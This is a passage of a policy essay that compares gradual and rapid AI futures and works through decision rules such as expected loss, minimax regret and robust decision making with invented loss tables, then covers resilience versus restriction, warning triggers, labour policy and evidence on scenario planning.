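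However, resistance doesn't guarantee a good ending. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns of organised conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and those it has displaced. Fear of what AI will become could cause such conflict before AI has the capabilities people fear. Including resistance in a scenario makes a smooth transition less likely, whether to catastrophe or to a benign outcome.

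The claim that a collapse would be permanent is harder to defend than the claim that harms accumulate. Europeans rebuilt after the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of them, so anyone predicting an irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could not do the same. A thirty-year collapse would still be a disaster, even if it did not count as existential.

### Avoiding catastrophe but falling short

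A gradual future could avoid all these harms and still be disappointing. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that preventing catastrophe isn't enough, because the future could still be far worse than it might have been. He compares today's world with a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours but without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. The gain in value from reaching that utopia might be very small compared with the further gain from reaching the best future people could achieve.

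MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, estimate the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures*”, raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best possible value would be as good as removing all risk of not surviving. These figures imply an 80 per cent chance of survival:

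| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Better future if we survive | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

MacAskill thinks the strongest reply is that nobody knows how to improve the long-run future in this way. Preventing an engineered pandemic is a clearer task than making a good civilisation better over centuries. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure for Flourishing. If a free and prosperous version of today's world would achieve 90 per cent of what is possible, the starting expected value is 72 per cent. Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 90 per cent, but perfecting the future would raise it only to 80.

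Among mundane outcomes, MacAskill's argument matters most for those that are hard to change later. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Gradual change might lead there if it spreads power and leaves room for debate, but it would not if it gave a few companies permanent control, even if most people were comfortable.

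### Objecting to the word "normal"

Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, objects to the name Narayanan and Kapoor chose for their view. In a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argued that calling AI normal makes it the latest step in a story in which technology always moves towards progress. People who hear it may conclude that they have to accept AI. Watters says that promoters of technology tell people they have no choice, whether the promised future is doom or abundance, and that people do have one.

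Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war American industry. If such interests also shape AI, a school that adopts a chatbot is accepting decisions that other people made for their own reasons, and the school can refuse them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer, because their essay rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Watters also acknowledges that they called AI "normal" to challenge hype and predictions of doom. But they use "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. A teacher who agrees with the description could easily accept the recommendation without asking whether the school needs AI at all. It is uncertain how often this happens, and the communities that resisted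 data centres in 2026 plainly felt able to refuse them.

### Comparing pace and value

Anyone comparing scenarios should record how fast change happens separately from how good the outcome is, because change at any pace can turn out well or badly. The description of a mundane scenario also needs to include who gains and who loses. All the futures below could begin with the same slow spread of AI through offices and public services.

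| Future | Pace | Value | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers share the gains | Gradual | Mostly good | Most workers and customers | People in shrinking trades |
| Owners keep the gains | Gradual | Mixed | People with capital | People who live on wages |
| Institutions pursue bad proxies | Gradual, possibly with a sudden end | Looks good at first, then bad | Organisations whose figures improve | People who can no longer steer them |
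| Institutions stop needing people | Gradual | Probably bad | Owners of capital, at least at first | Most other people |
| Small harms accumulate | Gradual, then sudden | Catastrophic | A few people, for a while | Nearly everyone |

A scenario in which an insurer takes twelve years to automate claims handling, for instance, should specify whether the savings go to customers, staff or shareholders. It should also specify whether customers can still appeal a rejected claim to a person with the knowledge and authority to overrule the system.

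## How to plan when the futures disagree

Governments, firms and charities must choose policies before they know which future they will get. A policy that works well if AI spreads slowly may fail if it advances quickly, so planners need a rule for comparing policies. One common rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. Another is to minimize the largest possible regret. Planners who don't trust anyone's probabilities can instead look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well in every scenario they consider.

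### Three decision rules

The table below applies the first two rules to an invented example in which a government has three options. It can wait and rely on existing laws. It can build resilience, for instance by helping hospitals defend their computers and setting up retraining schemes. Or it can restrict AI sharply by licensing developers and blocking the release of powerful models. Each loss combines the harm AI does with the cost of the policy, in arbitrary units. The losses are made up, but the probabilities are close to those the economists gave in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

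| Policy (invented figures) | Slow progress (40%) | Moderate progress (45%) | Rapid progress (15%) | Expected loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 19.5 | 80 |
| Build resilience | 5 | 8 | 50 | 13.1 | 30 |
| Restrict sharply | 40 | 25 | 20 | 30.3 | 40 |

Planners calculate the expected loss by multiplying each loss by the probability of that future and adding the results. For resilience, this gives 0.40 × 5 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 50 = 13.1, the lowest of the three.

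Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy in the same future. If progress is rapid, the best policy is sharp restriction, with a loss of 20, so a government that waited and lost 100 has a regret of 80. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is again resilience.

Savage's rule needs no probabilities, which is attractive when forecasters disagree, but its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 60, 60 and 0. The halt's maximum regret is 60, too high for it to be chosen. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the rapid future to 0, which raises the maximum regret of resilience from 30 to 50. Sharp restriction stays at 40 and becomes the recommended policy, although neither policy's losses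 have changed.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out another approach, robust decision making, at RAND in 2003. Analysts start with a policy and test it by computer in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it to handle them and test it again. Decision-makers then compare the revised policies and judge whether the conditions in which they would still fail are likely enough to worry about. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for drought.

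Three futures are far too few for a real analysis but enough to illustrate the reasoning. Resilience does badly only if progress is rapid, so the government could also prepare restrictions in advance and apply them if warning signs appeared. If this adaptive policy had losses of 6, 10 and 30, its expected loss would be 11.4 and its maximum regret 10. A government that could not tolerate a loss above 30 would have to reject all three original policies but could accept this one.

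### When an unlikely future deserves most of the effort

In the example, rapid progress has only a 15 per cent chance, but it accounts for 15 of the 19.5 points of expected loss from waiting. Moving from waiting to resilience reduces the expected loss from the rapid future by 7.5 points and from the moderate one by 0.9, but adds 2 points from the slow one. Without the rapid future, resilience would have a higher expected loss than waiting. A planner can therefore think gradual change much more likely and still devote most of the effort to preparing for rapid progress.

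This reasoning depends on how much the effort would reduce the loss, not on how large the loss is. If resilience lowered the loss from rapid progress only from 100 to 98, the expected loss from choosing it would be 20.3 and waiting would be better. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue in their RAND report that a forecast giving an event a 20 per cent chance is of little use to officials unless they know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the timing of advanced AI would differ under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

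Planners can also guard too heavily against the extreme future. Moving from resilience to sharp restriction cuts the rapid future's contribution to expected loss by another 4.5 points, but raises the contribution of the slow and moderate futures by 21.7. If slow and moderate progress keep the same relative odds, restriction has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of rapid progress exceeds about 46 per cent, and waiting only when it is below about 2.5 per cent. The four groups in the Karger survey put that chance at between 13 and 18 per cent on average, so with these losses they could all choose resilience without settling their disagreement.

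Neglecting the likely future does more harm when that future is harmful. If owners kept nearly all the gains from moderate progress and many workers became poorer, waiting might lead to a loss of 40 instead of 10. The expected loss from waiting would then be 33, with 18 points from the moderate future and 15 from the rapid one. A government that prepared only for a sudden emergency would be ignoring the larger part of that expected loss.

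### Planning around existential threats

Some planners organise their work around the worst outcomes. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends judging strategies across several scenarios using "threat models", which describe routes to an existential catastrophe, and "theories of victory", which describe ways to avoid one. It thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

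One reason to concentrate on these threats is that a small yearly risk adds up. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year becomes about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99^100), so Convergence Analysis argues that a good strategy should keep reducing the risk over time. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total over the century would be about 18 per cent. This is a good argument for lasting institutions and against treating one successful year or one safe model as proof that the danger has passed.

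Very large losses can overwhelm every other figure in the calculation. If the third column of the invented table described extinction, with losses 100 times as large, sharp restriction would have the lowest expected loss once the chance of that future passed about 0.8 per cent, rather than 46 per cent. The median estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 0.4 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts, would therefore lead to opposite policies.

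Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. They are right that nobody should base a licensing law on the difference between 0.4 and 3 per cent. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much precaution to take, and taking none makes sense only if the risk is very small or precaution would not reduce it.

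Slowing AI down might not be the safest choice in every scenario. Convergence Analysis points out that someone who prefers advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five might change their mind if they learned that making it safe was easy, because an earlier arrival would bring its benefits sooner. AI could also help people deal with other existential dangers, so a policy that minimises the risk from AI may not minimise the total risk.

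### Resilience or restriction

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in itself. They argue that drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligence is hard to control would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The loss of 40 from sharp restriction in the slow future represents this danger.

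They explained what they meant by drastic measures in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It replies to Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan say that such action tends to have three features:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before there is clear evidence that the harm will happen.
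- It limits the freedom of people or companies that are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It avoids the normal process of lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every such measure, but they think governments need a stronger justification for measures that have more of these features.

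Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restriction works badly for AI. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons need hard-to-obtain enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Its basic methods are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the public can get capabilities close to those of the best systems within months. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control freely downloadable models and perhaps even paid access to other models, then tighten the controls as AI became cheaper to build.

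They also warn that restricting a technology can make ordinary people less safe, as US limits on encryption would have done if they had lasted. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

Resilience, by contrast, can reduce harm whatever its source. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download many of them. Attackers can use these tools, but defenders have better access to their own systems and now use the tools in routine testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. In a guide to their views, they add that resilience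 matters for diffuse harms, which makes it useful in a gradual future as well as a crisis.

Another RAND paper gives a commercial reason for the same policy. If AI risks become more common and serious, a country's net benefit from AI will depend on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and social disruption. This helps explain why the invented table gives resilience a loss of only 5 even in the slow future.

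If restriction delays dangerous capabilities by only a few months, it is also less valuable in the rapid future than the table assumes. Suppose it reduced the loss there to 45 instead of 20. Restriction would then have the lowest expected loss only if the chance of rapid progress exceeded about 84 per cent, instead of 46. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair hospital systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that testing models before release could help if governments did it well.

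The May essay is about misuse, and their case is weaker for other dangers. Better screening of biological orders would stop some attackers no matter who built the AI they used, but there may be no equivalent defence against a system that its developer can't control. After the breaches of 2026, controls inside AI companies clearly matter as well as defences outside them.

The AI Futures Project objects to treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. The objection is strong in the invented example. If planners left out the rapid future and kept the relative odds of the other two, the expected loss would be 5.3 for waiting and 6.6 for resilience. They would then reject the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor want, so even the case for this moderate policy depends partly on taking an unlikely future seriously.

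Resilience is also hard for governments to deliver. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies quickly. If a government achieved only half the planned protection against rapid progress, its loss in that scenario would be 75 instead of 50. Resilience would still have a lower expected loss than waiting (16.9 compared with 19.5), but it would lose most of its advantage.

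*Radical Optionality* proposes an approach between resilience and restriction, in which governments build the capacity to oversee advanced AI now so that they can choose a response later. The proposal assumes a real possibility that AI will be as important as the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what it will be able to do. Under those assumptions, trained staff and legal access to information are worth having even if officials never use them to stop a release. A critic could reply that governments tend to use the powers they have, and Kapoor and Narayanan worry that control over AI releases would keep expanding. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting officials inspect models but not ban them.

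### Warning signs and comfortable futures

Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. Sarma and colleagues think planning for difficult scenarios also tends to produce tools that work in easier ones.

This advice is sound for skills, equipment and information. A hospital that can keep working during an AI-assisted cyberattack can also cope with an ordinary one. But the advice doesn't extend to prohibitions, which may be useful if AI advances quickly and burdensome if it advances slowly. Slow progress isn't necessarily comfortable either. For a ministry that expects AI to pay for itself, the inconvenient scenario may be that productivity hardly rises while junior workers can't find jobs.

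The RAND report argues that if governments prepare too little for rapid AI, the failure will be obvious, but the harm from preparing too much is harder to see. Nobody can count the products that were never invented or the small companies that rules discouraged. Sarma and colleagues add that someone could use the danger of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precaution. They therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

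For other measures, they match the timing of the response to the kind of evidence available.

| Policy area | When to act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | The danger can exist before the product is on sale |
| Research, infrastructure and skills | Continuously | These take years to develop |
| Jobs and retraining | When effects on work or pay appear | Officials can measure the effects and adjust the response |

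Governments can delay most of the spending in the last row until they see who loses work, but they need to build the payment systems and training capacity beforehand. The legislation and administration alone can take years.

Sarma and colleagues also want officials to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both show how hard it is to write a clear trigger. Anthropic's own figures for August 2026 put the company well past 50 per cent if "substantially" covers all the work in which Claude did large parts, but only about halfway to that threshold if it covers only the work Claude led. METR's current tests are too short to measure reliably whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks.

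The RAND report itself cautions against tying an automatic response to these signs. AI has already passed professional exams and overtaken tests that researchers expected to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Flexible triggers avoid a foolish automatic response, but they make it easy to keep postponing a decision. A government could limit delays by naming in advance who must review the policy and how many weeks they have.

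In the invented example, if the warning came too late, the adaptive policy's loss from rapid progress would be 50, the same as with ordinary resilience, and the government would have paid for the extra preparation in every future. The adaptive policy beats ordinary resilience only if the warning has at least a 43 per cent chance of coming in time. This calculation ignores false alarms, which could lead the government to impose costly restrictions in a slow future.

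Officials may therefore need to watch the fastest users of AI more closely than they watch the average firm. The AI Futures Project thinks the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. A trigger based on the share of ordinary businesses using AI could miss rapid change in all three. It would still be useful for labour policy, where ordinary businesses matter most.

Even good triggers may not help if AI advances very quickly. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed institutions would not be ready on the shortest timelines. They propose starting at once with whatever governments can do quickly. This is reasonable, but it means their programme is better suited to slow and moderate futures than their warning about comfortable futures might suggest.

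### Labour policy under three views

Labour policy is a good test of whether people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides opinion into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. The "patient" expect it to replace some work and assist with other work over several decades. The "excited" expect it to create more opportunities for workers than it removes.

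They disagree mainly about how quickly AI will become useful at work and how many new jobs it will create. The evidence Tawil collected in the spring of 2026 supported more than one group. In one test, professionals judged answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to be as good as or better than a human expert's on 83 per cent of tasks, which took people about seven hours on average. In another test, of freelance projects lasting several days, the best system matched the human standard on only 4.17 per cent. Newer systems may do better, but the choice of test can greatly affect a forecast about jobs.

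Tawil recommends two policies that he considers sound under all three views. The first is to collect better data. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but its survey reveals little about how or how much they use it. He wants researchers to track what AI can reliably do, how the earliest adopters use it, and whether it assists workers or replaces them. The second is to run trials of short training courses and wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and then find one with lower pay.

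For example, someone might lose a job paying $60,000 a year and find another paying $45,000. If the insurance covered half the difference, it would pay $7,500 a year. A trial with 10,000 such people would cost $75 million a year, which a large government could easily afford even if AI caused little disruption. Covering two million people would cost $15 billion a year, so a successful trial would not show whether the government could afford the full scheme.

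In the future that the alarmed expect, wage insurance would also give nothing to people who can't find any job, since it only helps those who find new work at lower pay. Training has a similar problem because the skills it teaches can become obsolete. Tawil notes that this is partly why the benefits of an important earlier American programme faded. Research suggests that technical courses raise pay more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

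These policies are robust in that they would rarely waste money, but they would not be enough in every future. Tawil calls them deliberately modest and admits that they lean towards the patient view. He also asks researchers to identify thresholds that would justify stronger action, which matters because the three views could come true one after another. Adoption might be slow for years, as the patient expect, until a breakthrough removes the main obstacles. A government that had used those years to test payments and collect data would be much better placed than one that had taken slow adoption as proof that nothing would change.

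### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

There is some evidence that scenario planning improves decisions, but little of it comes from AI policy. In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared management students who used scenario planning with others who used conventional planning tools. The scenario planners were less influenced by how a choice was worded and scored higher on a measure of decision quality. But a student exercise lacks the budgets, rivalries and years of delay that affect real decisions.

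Research on companies covers real results, but it is harder to separate cause from effect. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed in 2008 how well large firms were preparing for the future, then examined their performance in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33 per cent more profitable than the average. But their preparation involved more than scenarios, and good managers may both plan carefully and earn higher profits for other reasons.

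Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a narrower question: whether scenarios can cover events that later happen. Their program, Polyscene, started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and generated scenarios of up to five events. In these scenarios, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did by January 2026. For shipping through the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

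These results are promising, but the researchers built the program after the events and may have chosen rules or countries that suited the known outcomes, even unintentionally. A scenario that includes an event is also useful only if someone acts on it, and most of Shell's decision centres failed to do so in 1972. Tetlock found that working through scenarios can also make experts' forecasts less accurate.

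Scenario exercises may therefore be better at improving plans than at estimating probabilities. A government could test this by giving similar departments the same policy problem and having only half of them do an AI scenario exercise. Each department would record its plan and budget in advance, and independent reviewers would later judge how well the plans coped with what happened. If the exercise changed departments' reports but not their budgets, it would have improved their discussion of the future without making them better prepared for it.
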